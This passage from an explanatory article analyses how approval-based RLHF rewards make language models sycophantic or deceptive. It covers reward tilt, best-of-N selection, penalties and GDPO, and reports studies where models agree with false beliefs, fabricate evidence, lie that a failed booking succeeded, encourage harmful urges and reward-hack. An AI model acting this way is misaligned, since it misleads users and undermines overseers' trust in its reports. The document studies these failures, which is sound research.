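| The same, except that one agreeing answer in ten loses 99% of the time | −0.095 | 25% | 34% | 63% |
| As in the first row, except that one correction in twenty scores 2 points higher | +0.305 | 22% | 13% | 0.2% |

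In the second row, raters still choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but a few terrible agreeing answers pull the average below zero. Agreement falls, as the negative tilt predicts, only while β is below about 0.1, and by less than 0.05 percentage points. At larger β, the policy drops the terrible answers and uses the other nine in ten agreeing answers. In the third row, the tilt is positive, but a few outstanding corrections come to dominate the policy's answers as β grows.

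So the average tilt can mislead in either direction. Shapira and colleagues prove that its sign is linked to the change in behaviour only under weak pressure, and they warn that rare high rewards can dominate when pressure is stronger. A developer auditing a reward model should therefore check the highest-scoring answers of each kind as well as the averages.

### Picking the best of N answers

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged, sample N answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest reward. Let U be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Best-of-N selection multiplies the answer's starting probability by N × U^(N−1). With N = 8, the top answer becomes eight times as likely and a median one falls to about a sixteenth of its starting probability. The covariance result has the same form as before:

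change in agreement = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward ranks the answers. If every agreeing answer scored even slightly above every correcting one, the selected answer would agree unless all N samples were corrections. A model that agrees 20% of the time would then return an agreeing answer 59% of the time with N = 4 and 83% with N = 8. Real scores overlap, so the increase is slower, but a small, consistent tilt toward agreement still matters more here than it would in training with a strong KL penalty.

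### Reward tilt in real reward models

To find out how common the tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, for instance that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others the user challenges an answer the model has already given and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers sampled 64 answers under a hidden instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

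The agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrections on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. These reward models therefore do not score agreement higher in general, but they do so often enough to cause damage if training optimizes strongly for reward on those prompts.

The percentage is approximate for two reasons. The two hidden instructions may have produced different styles, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or emotional tone. Some prompts also contain no false belief. In one template the user suggests the correct answer, and one published example asks for the model's favourite colour.

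*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of several reward models, avoids most of the style problem by scoring bare statements that differ only in the answer they name. It reports how often a reward model that had a question right switches to a wrong answer once the user suggests it. The rate depended heavily on the benchmark and the model. An older DeBERTa-type model switched on 55 to 87% of questions, a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters on 34 to 60%, and its 8-billion-parameter relative on 20 to 37%.

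The comparison within the Skywork family suggests that larger reward models tilt less toward agreement, though the larger model still tilted substantially. Shapira and colleagues found similar tilt in small and large models and concluded that size alone does not help. However, their three models came from different developers and used different data, so the Skywork comparison is better evidence about size.

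### Does more pressure produce more agreement?

Shapira and colleagues next split the prompts into those with a positive tilt and those with a negative tilt, then applied best-of-N selection to a different model's ordinary answers. As N grew, agreement with the user rose on the positive-tilt prompts and fell on the negative-tilt ones. The researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers, so this result was likely. But the test shows that a tilt measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers another model writes without them.

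They also compared that model with a version trained further by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm older than GRPO. The PPO version agreed with users more often. This is consistent with the theory, but one before-and-after comparison cannot establish whether the tilt or some other change in training caused the increase. The increase is also a little surprising because most prompts had a negative tilt. Large increases on a minority of prompts could outweigh small decreases elsewhere, or the reward used in the PPO run may have tilted differently from the three they measured.

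An earlier experiment found the same pattern outside factual questions. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had a model comment on 300 poems, with the user claiming either to like or to dislike each one. They measured how much more often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem than when the user claimed to dislike it. When they used UltraRM, a public reward model, to pick the best comment, this difference widened as the number of comments to choose from increased, up to 32.

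Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied this process by training models, with a language model as the judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite. Claude Opus wrote the judges' grading criteria from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy, but some of the criteria came close to rewarding it directly. The social harmony criteria, for example, rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

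After 10 training steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points at step 250, 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000, by which point all 20 pairs differed in the same direction. This is the clearest evidence here that continued optimisation enlarges a bias in the reward, but the effect can be modest. The final rates were 39.9% for the copies trained to show the values and 36.9% for their counterparts, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce a difference. Twenty values picked at random gave differences in both directions.

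### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the user's mistake. Based on the second reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. That person certainly holds the misconception, while an independent rater may not.

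Suppose 10% of people hold a misconception, and they choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time while everyone else chooses it 30% of the time. Independent raters drawn from the whole population would choose agreement 36% of the time, which gives a reward tilt of −0.58. The people who write prompts stating the misconception would choose agreement 90% of the time, which gives a tilt of +2.2 and reverses the ranking of the same two answers. Independent raters help much less when the misconception is popular. If 60% of people held it, independent raters would choose agreement 66% of the time and the tilt would still be positive.

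A direct test would compare a reward model fitted to authors' ratings with one fitted to strangers' ratings of the same pairs of answers. Shapira and colleagues did not run this test, and nobody else seems to have either. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

Chatbot Arena can help test the conjecture because its visitors vote on answers to prompts they typed themselves. They showed a stronger preference than HH-RLHF raters for validating invalid moral claims, which supports the conjecture. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted how often only the preferred answer agreed inappropriately, and subtracted how often only the rejected one did. The difference was 2.0 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 in HH-RLHF, where crowd workers chose as if they had written the requests. It was 0.1 in Community Alignment.

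When users made an invalid claim but seemed open to disagreement, Chatbot Arena voters favored the less validating answer by 3.5 points, while HH-RLHF raters favored the more validating one by 6.7 points. Perhaps people who invite criticism of their own ideas want it more than an onlooker would guess. The datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm this, and no one has compared the sycophancy of models trained on each.

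The flattery experiments by Cheng and colleagues don't support a larger effect for people's own affairs either. In the preprint's two experiments, affirmation raised the rated quality of a reply by about 9%, whether participants discussed their own conflict or imagined being in someone else's. However, one experiment used a live conversation and the other a single written reply. Participants who imagined a conflict also answered from the user's perspective, so neither group resembles a detached annotator.

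The best-known case from a deployed product fits the conjecture better. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) suggests that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. The company believed that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

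Users who press those buttons are rating answers to their own prompts, so the conjectured risk applies here. But the update also changed how the model handled memory and fresher data, and OpenAI believes each change may have contributed. The company did not report training a version on independent ratings of the same conversations. The small group of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it, which explains why a test based on users' approval did not stop the launch.

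Training on users' feedback can teach a model to manipulate them as well as agree with them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), models trained on simulated users' feedback developed manipulative strategies for getting positive ratings, and standard evaluations could miss these strategies. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show that this can happen but not how often real users would reward manipulation.

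The conjecture is plausible but unproven. A developer who already has users' ratings could test part of it cheaply by asking strangers to rate a sample of the same pairs, then comparing how the two groups chose on pairs that involve false beliefs.

### Cancelling the tilt with a correctness reward

A verifier can outweigh the raters' preference. Suppose training adds a reward c to every correct answer and nothing to wrong ones. The agreeing answer's lead shrinks from 0.405 to 0.405 − c, so any c above 0.405 reverses it. At β = 5, with the starting model still agreeing 20% of the time, the policy's final rate of agreement is:

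| Reward for a correct answer | Agreeing answer's lead | Final agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.405 | 65% |
| 0.405 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.5 | −0.095 | 13% |
| 1 | −0.595 | 1.3% |

The correctness reward needed to reverse the agreeing answer's lead depends on how often raters prefer that answer. If they chose it 80% of the time, the lead would be 1.39, and a correctness reward of 1 would not reverse it. A reward of 1 is enough only if fewer than about 73% of raters prefer the agreeing answer.

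The reversal also occurs only on prompts that have a verifier. If 40% of the prompts with false beliefs had one and c were 1, agreement would fall to 1.3% on those prompts and stay at 65% on the rest, for an average of 40%. This calculation treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit of correcting users on mathematics might carry over to questions nobody can check, but this doesn't follow from the formula.

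### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreeing answers instead. They require that, on a prompt containing a false belief, the trained policy agree no more often than the starting model did. Among the many policies that meet this constraint, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the policy that ordinary RLHF would have produced, to preserve as much of the rest of the training as possible.

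The constraint limits only the total probability of agreeing, so the closest permitted policy moves probability from agreeing answers to correcting ones and keeps the relative probabilities within each group as RLHF left them. For example, if RLHF made a clear agreeing answer twice as likely as a confusing one, it remains twice as likely. Subtracting a fixed amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer has this same effect.

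The size of λ follows from the odds. Ordinary RLHF multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the two average weights, and the deduction multiplies them by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting rate when these two factors cancel, which happens when

λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / β

If m₁ is no larger than m₀, RLHF has not increased agreement and the penalty λ is zero. In the 60% example, m₁/m₀ is 1.5^β, so λ is 0.405 for any β, which equals the raters' tilt. In the earlier table's example with a few terrible agreeing answers, λ is 0.38 at β = 5 even though the average tilt is negative. A developer who set the penalty from the average tilt would have applied none, and agreement would have risen to 63%.

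This method keeps training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't reduce it, so a starting model that agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time still does so after training. The exact version also needs a separate λ for each prompt, which is impractical at scale and may not generalize to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single λ that keeps the average rate constant.

A single penalty can keep the average agreement rate constant while agreement on particular prompts changes a lot. Suppose half the prompts have a tilt of +0.405 and the other half −0.405, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time on both. At β = 5, a shared penalty of about 0.22 keeps the average at 20%, but agreement rises to 39% on the first half and falls to 1% on the second.

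To apply the penalty, the developer must know which beliefs are false. This requires less knowledge than a verifier does, because a developer may know that a claim is wrong without knowing the right answer. But the developer still has to judge facts, and the method was meant to help where raters do that badly. If the developer penalised agreement on every prompt, the penalty would also cancel the reward for agreeing with users who are right. If agreement with true beliefs started at 80%, with the same 60% preference, it would stay there instead of rising to 97%.

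Training also needs a detector for agreement. Agreement is hard to detect when a user only hints at a belief, or when an answer endorses the belief by leaving out objections to it. Any practical detector will make mistakes, and a policy may learn to exploit them during training, for example by supporting a false claim in wording that the detector classes as neutral.

Papadatos and Freedman had already reduced sycophancy with a similar penalty under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, so it remains untested whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one.

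## Does training on approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Training on approval can make a policy right more often, or it can make its mistakes harder to notice. The theory of Shapira and colleagues explains why a policy comes to agree with false beliefs more often, but it does not establish whether people find the wrong answers more believable. Wen and colleagues tested this by paying people to judge a model's outputs from before and after RLHF.

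### Reading questions and programs

Their reading task came from QuALITY, a dataset of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words and word fragments that a language model processes). For each question they kept the correct choice and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic problems, and the model received the reward described earlier for passing the two simplest tests.

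The reading task had two reward models. A task-specific one imitated people's verdicts on answers and their supporting arguments, and a general one learned from Chatbot Arena votes. The researchers used PPO to train a separate policy on each reward, starting from models with about 7 billion parameters.

Thirty-five native English speakers, hired through Upwork, had three minutes to read the passage and the model's argument and decide which choice was correct. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. A correct verdict on a reading question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50. For programs, pay ranged from $1 for a fully confident mistake to $9 for a fully confident correct verdict. The evaluators therefore had a financial incentive to judge correctly, and they didn't know whether the model had produced an output before or after training.

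| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any column. The false positive rate, in the last row, covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points on programs.

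The first two rows also show which outputs received the extra approval. An evaluator errs by approving a wrong output or rejecting a correct one. If correctness stayed level, the share of all outputs that were both wrong and approved grew by half the sum of the increases in approval and evaluator error. For programs, that is 14.35 points, so practically all the extra approval went to wrong programs. For the task-specific reading reward, it is 10.8 points, more than the whole rise in approval, which means that evaluators also approved fewer correct answers. By the end, they were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

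The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the starting model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the programming result. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied on running tests, and the programs often passed every test the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test the evaluator tried. On the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and defended one choice throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from defending one choice to defending the other.

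Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness and had people judge 160 of the questions again. Correctness rose, and evaluators approved wrong outputs much less often than after training on the approval rewards. This control suggests that the choice of reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors persuasive.

### The missing stories

The training code changes how the reading results should be interpreted. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that it cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. During reinforcement learning, neither reward model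 received the story, and each scored an argument using only the question, the two choices and the argument itself. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the policy was choosing the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time by the end.

They then fixed the set-up for the general reward by giving the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and having the policy give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

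In a further run, Chandna and colleagues restored the missing-story faults and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. In the original, the learned reward rose while accuracy fell, but that pattern did not return in this run. Chandna and colleagues attribute the pattern entirely to the missing stories, which this comparison does not support. The older model or its prompt probably contributed too.

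They did not repeat the human study. The repaired policy still gave wrong answers to 28% of the questions, and nobody has measured whether people find those answers more convincing than the starting model's mistakes. They also did not retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. They found that the prompt limit cut off roughly a third of the programming problems. A limit of 384 tokens on the model's output may also have rewarded dense code, which would help explain why the students struggled to read it. These limits make the programming result less certain but do not refute it.

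Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators in practice also have limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model. Their own evaluators had the passage but only three minutes, and most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens. The paper's appendix also lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, although it doesn't mention the shortened stories. The defence is much weaker for the policy. A human evaluator's lack of time is no reason to hide the story from the model that has to answer the question, and a developer who noticed the problem would normally fix it.

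People in the study approved more wrong answers after the model was trained. The coding faults don't change that measurement, but they undermine the claim that ordinary RLHF caused the increase.

### When persuasion is all that training can improve

A simple calculation shows why the missing stories mattered so much. On a question with two choices, guessing is right half the time. The most reward that a policy can gain by becoming more accurate is

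(attainable accuracy − 0.5) × premium

where the premium is the average extra reward for a correct answer over an equally well-argued wrong one. If about 13% of the examples contained enough information, a policy that got all of those right and guessed the rest would reach an accuracy of about 56%. The premium was close to zero, because a reward model without the story has little basis for telling a correct answer from a wrong one. The product of the two is almost nothing. A better-sounding argument still raised the reward, so persuasiveness was the only thing left for training to improve.

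If either factor is zero, accuracy earns no reward. The uninformed reward model may have mattered more than the other fault. Wen and colleagues' control policy, which was trained on true correctness, became more accurate even though it probably had the same shortened stories. If so, a policy with very little information could still learn something from a reward that tracked the truth.

Real training rarely fails this completely, but partial failures are common. Hurried raters, like those in Hosking and colleagues' study, give only a little weight to anything that takes work to verify. A policy also gets some questions it cannot answer, and on those a convincing guess scores higher than an unconvincing one unless the reward gives credit for admitting uncertainty.

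### Models that have the facts when the grader does not

The opposite arrangement, in which the policy has the facts and the grader doesn't, is a better test of whether approval training separates what a model treats as true from what it claims. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a simulated shop where the assistant had a table of each product's features and the customer could learn about them only by asking. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customers. It chose between two assistants right after each conversation, before finding out whether the purchase was any good. The researchers then trained assistants on these choices.

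Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, compared the assistants before and after this training. They varied what the assistant's table contained about the feature that the customer wanted in the cheapest product, and recorded how often the assistant claimed that the product had it. For the assistant built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

| Feature in the assistant's table | Claimed as present before training | Claimed as present after training |
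|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table showed the feature was absent, the odds of a false claim rose about sixteenfold. The missing-story problem cannot explain this, because the assistant had the answer in its prompt.

To estimate what the model treated as true, Liang and colleagues also asked it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They summarised the relationship in a Bullshit Index, named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech that disregards the truth:

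index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's probability that a statement is true and whether the model claims it is. An index of 0 means the claims follow the probabilities closely, and 1 means they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

Indifference is one explanation, but the index would also rise if the model lowered its threshold for making a claim. Suppose a model's probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever the probability is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although the probability still determines every claim. The table is consistent with some lowering of the threshold, since the trained assistant still claimed features more often when they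 were present. Either change would mislead customers, but a model with a lower threshold still makes claims that are connected to the truth, unlike an indifferent one. The multiple-choice probability is also a model output, produced by a different prompt, so it is only indirect evidence of what the model represents internally.

Approval training also made paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, more harmful. An example is praising a fund's past returns and leaving out its risks. Liang and colleagues scored customers' purchases from −1 for a product without the required feature to 1 for the cheapest suitable one. With other misleading features held constant, a paltering answer lowered this score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. A verifier that checked each sentence separately could miss paltering, because every sentence might be true.

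### Rating the answer after seeing the outcome

If the grader's ignorance causes the problem, giving the grader more information should reduce it. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues trained a second group of assistants in the same shop, but the simulated customers chose between assistants only after finding out what they had bought. This second group learned to admit when no product met the requirement.

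The researchers then tested an assistant of each kind on 200 people recruited through Prolific.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical, so a developer who relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was almost three times as high for the other assistant. This is the best evidence here that training on approval can harm real people, although the approval used in training was simulated. It also shows that preference labels can support truthful answers if raters learn the relevant facts first. The method is less suited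 to advice whose consequences take years to appear or are hard to simulate.

The 2026 human experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* support the point about feedback. Language models were very effective at persuading people of false answers to science questions. Participants who received outside feedback on correctness took a model's record into account and were harder for an unreliable model to persuade, but their adjustment was far from perfect. Raters in preference training usually get no such feedback.

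### What models learn from users' ratings

Ratings from users give a policy more to exploit than ratings from paid annotators do. A policy normally has no information about the annotator, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general, whereas a user's messages may reveal what that user wants to hear.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* tested this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one scenario, an assistant's booking tool failed without the user seeing the error. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it admitted the failure, and training taught it to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the trip was a good idea, or continue without mentioning the failure. In another scenario, users described harmful urges, and only 2% of them rewarded the assistant for encouraging those urges.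 The assistant learned to encourage that 2% while giving the rest appropriate advice.

The researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, this stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Training still rewards any deception that a filter like this misses.

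Other experiments found smaller effects. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), feedback from users, 10% of whom were biased, raised a model's deception rate from 26.9% to 30.5% under one training method and from 27.9% to 31.1% under another. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) also reports that a model became less honest after training on answers that biased users preferred, again with simulated preferences.

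Evidence from real users is scarcer. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chatbot whose developers trained a second model to predict users' thumbs-ups. This model ranked versions of the chatbot much as their preference reward model did, but the developers judged it unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement learning. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often ignored useful clarifying questions earlier on. The model therefore gave higher scores to flattery and long answers, and the developers used it only as an extra score for choosing among sampled answers. This shows that a score can be good enough for comparing existing models and still be a bad training target, though the developers did not measure truthfulness.

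### When bluffing pays better than trying

A model can learn to bluff even if its reward doesn't depend on human approval. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies training that rewards some claims without checking them. In one task, a model has to decide whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "correct", it receives a reward b with no check. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it receives a reward r only if a program confirms the failure. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff, and the model still receives b.

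An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p × r on average. It beats the bluff when

p × r / b > 1

One of Bottman and Oblomkov's code models succeeded in 73.5% of its attempts before reinforcement learning, so their rule required r to be at least 1.36 times b. They tested the rule in seven conditions, covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing in most of the cases where it could, but honesty usually collapsed in runs below it.

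The exceptions occurred when the model improved at the honest task quickly enough. In four runs at a ratio of 0.95 on logic puzzles, honesty fell at first and then recovered to between 68 and 85%. In four matching runs, the researchers rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start, and honesty collapsed in all four. Better attempts earned no extra reward in those runs, so getting better at the task could not make honesty recover. Rewarding honest attempts too much caused a different error. At a ratio of 3, both code models labeled about half of the correct functions as buggy.

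The same comparison applies roughly to preference training, where the bluff is a confident claim that the rater can't check. Training the model to solve more of the problems properly raises p, which makes honesty more competitive even if the raters stay the same.

### Whether the model still represents the truth

A model that makes false claims may still represent the truth internally. Researchers look for this with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. In one set of Bottman and Oblomkov's logic puzzles, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning could still identify the truth after the model's honesty had dropped sharply.

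Wen and colleagues got a different result. Their probe was nearly perfect at detecting bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on their own RLHF model. The probe may have failed to transfer because they built it from very simple examples, such as a model answering yes or no to whether it is a helpful AI. Alternatively, their programming model, which solved only about a third of the problems at the start, may often have had no internal sign that a program was wrong. In those cases, its persuasive wrong answers would be mistakes rather than lies.

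Probes can also mislead in the other direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that probes may detect how likely or coherent a statement is instead of whether the model believes it.

Training can also damage the model's ability to recognise falsehoods. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward was almost entirely the change in a simulated juror's belief in the defendant's guilt. With a sceptical juror, the average number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

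Wei and colleagues then showed the models fabricated claims next to the evidence and asked whether the claims were true. Models from later in training accepted more of the same fabrications, and they made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial than when asked separately. The models therefore made some of the false claims because they failed to recognise them as false.

Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they used misleading and coercive tactics about as often as before. Penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half but did little to improve recognition. It also made the models less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty.

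There is some evidence of a related change in much larger models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared an early and a late reinforcement learning checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the development of OpenAI's o3. The model's tendency to lie depended only slightly on its beliefs about the grader at the early checkpoint, but heavily at the late one. The comparison covers reinforcement learning as a whole, so it cannot isolate the effect of rewards for approval.

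## Adding the two rewards into one number

One way to combine a verifier with a preference reward model is the weighted total introduced earlier:

R = w × correctness + v × approval

When the two rewards are added, a high score on one makes up for a low score on the other, so a wrong answer can earn a high total if raters like it enough. How often this happens depends on the weight given to each reward and on how the training program turns the totals into updates.

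### How large the correctness weight has to be

In the earlier example with four answers, the correct, plain answer had an approval of 0.4 and the wrong, fluent one had 0.9. With v = 1 and w = 0.3, their totals are 0.7 and 0.9, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The correct answer ranks higher once w exceeds 0.5, the gap between the two approvals. The last column of the table gives the share of correct answers after training with the same KL penalty as in that example (β = 0.2).

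| Correctness weight | Total, correct and plain | Total, correct and fluent | Total, wrong and fluent | Initial advantage, wrong and fluent | Final share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | +1.14 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.9 | +0.52 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | +0.06 | 93% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | −0.29 | 99% |

Even a weight of 0.3 helps a lot here, because the policy can give an answer that is both correct and fluent. On a harder question, it might only be able to choose between a correct but plain answer and a wrong but fluent one. With the same weight, it would then be correct 27% of the time.

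When the weight w is 0.6, every correct answer gets a higher reward than every wrong one. The wrong, fluent answer still starts with a slightly positive advantage, because its reward of 0.9 is above the group mean until w reaches 0.65. As training makes correct answers more common, the mean rises and this answer's advantage turns negative.

Approval in this example lies between 0 and 1, so w = 1 is always enough. A reward model's scores are unbounded. As calculated earlier, a correctness reward of 1 is too small once more than about 73% of raters prefer the wrong answer. A developer can choose a very large w to be safe, but approval then has little influence on prompts that produce both right and wrong answers. Raising w from 1 to 10 shrinks the difference in advantage between the two correct answers from 0.67 to 0.08.

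### When every sampled answer is wrong

Group normalisation can cancel the weights altogether. Suppose the policy samples several answers to a hard question and all of them are wrong. Each has a correctness of 0, so an answer with approval aᵢ gets a total of v × aᵢ. If the approvals have mean ā and standard deviation s, the totals have mean v × ā and standard deviation v × s. It follows that

advantage = (v × aᵢ − v × ā) / (v × s) = (aᵢ − ā) / s

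The weight v cancels out, so four wrong answers with approvals of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 get advantages of −1.45, −0.29, +0.48 and +1.26 whether v is 1 or 0.001. Training programs usually add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The constant matters only if v × s is about as small as it is.

The verifier's reward alone would have produced no update for this group, but adding even a small preference reward trains the policy at full strength towards the wrong answer with the highest preference score.

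The same cancellation happens when every answer is correct, since subtracting the mean removes w. This does no obvious harm, because the policy then learns only which correct answers people prefer.

In mixed groups, the weights work as intended. With w = 1 and v = 0.1, the two wrong answers in the original example differ by 0.7 in approval and 0.14 in advantage. In the all-wrong group, the same approval difference produces an advantage difference of 2.7, almost 20 times as large. Approval therefore has the most influence when the verifier gives every answer the same score.

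All-wrong groups are common on hard questions. If the policy is right 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers are all wrong. If it is right 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 are. Raters probably also miss more errors on hard questions, so the approval score is likely to be least reliable when it is the only reward that differs between answers.

An update based on approval could still be useful if, among wrong answers, raters preferred those that were nearly right or admitted doubt. But the crowd raters in Hosking and colleagues' study gave cautious answers the lowest scores, so this preference is not a safe assumption.

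Hu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *LightningRL*. They trained models that can produce several tokens in one step, and rewarded both correct answers and speed. When every answer in a group was wrong, the speed reward dominated the total. They report that this often led to reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better at the intended task.

### Normalising each reward separately

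*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related loss of information. In its example, two answers to one prompt each receive two rewards of 0 or 1, so each answer's total is 0, 1 or 2. Whether the two totals are (0, 1), (0, 2) or (1, 2), the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. (The formula used so far would give ±1, but the paper uses the sample standard deviation, which is larger.) An answer that beats the other on both rewards is therefore reinforced no more strongly than one that beats it on only one.

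Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them. For correctness and approval, this gives

advantage = w × normalised correctness + v × normalised approval

With equal weights, reward totals of (0, 2) give advantages of ±1.4142, while totals of (0, 1) still give ±0.7071. A final step then divides all the advantages by their spread across the whole batch of prompts, which keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards.

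GDPO does not resolve a direct conflict between the rewards. If one of two answers is correct but disliked and the other is wrong but liked, the two normalised rewards are exact opposites and add up to zero when weighted equally. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO produces non-zero advantages when three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each reward's own advantages are non-zero, but they also cancel when added with equal weights.

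Separate normalisation also changes the effect of the weights. In the four-answer example with w = v = 1, the wrong but fluent answer has an advantage of −0.29 under the ordinary sum and +0.14 under GDPO before the batch step. This happens because approval varied less than correctness in that group, and GDPO rescales both to the same spread. It would also amplify noise, since approvals of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 give the same advantages as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

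To test the method on tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained small models to choose the right software function and its inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured how well the call matched a reference, and the other was 1 if the output had the required structure. The table gives averages over five runs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
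| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Group normalisation of the sum | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

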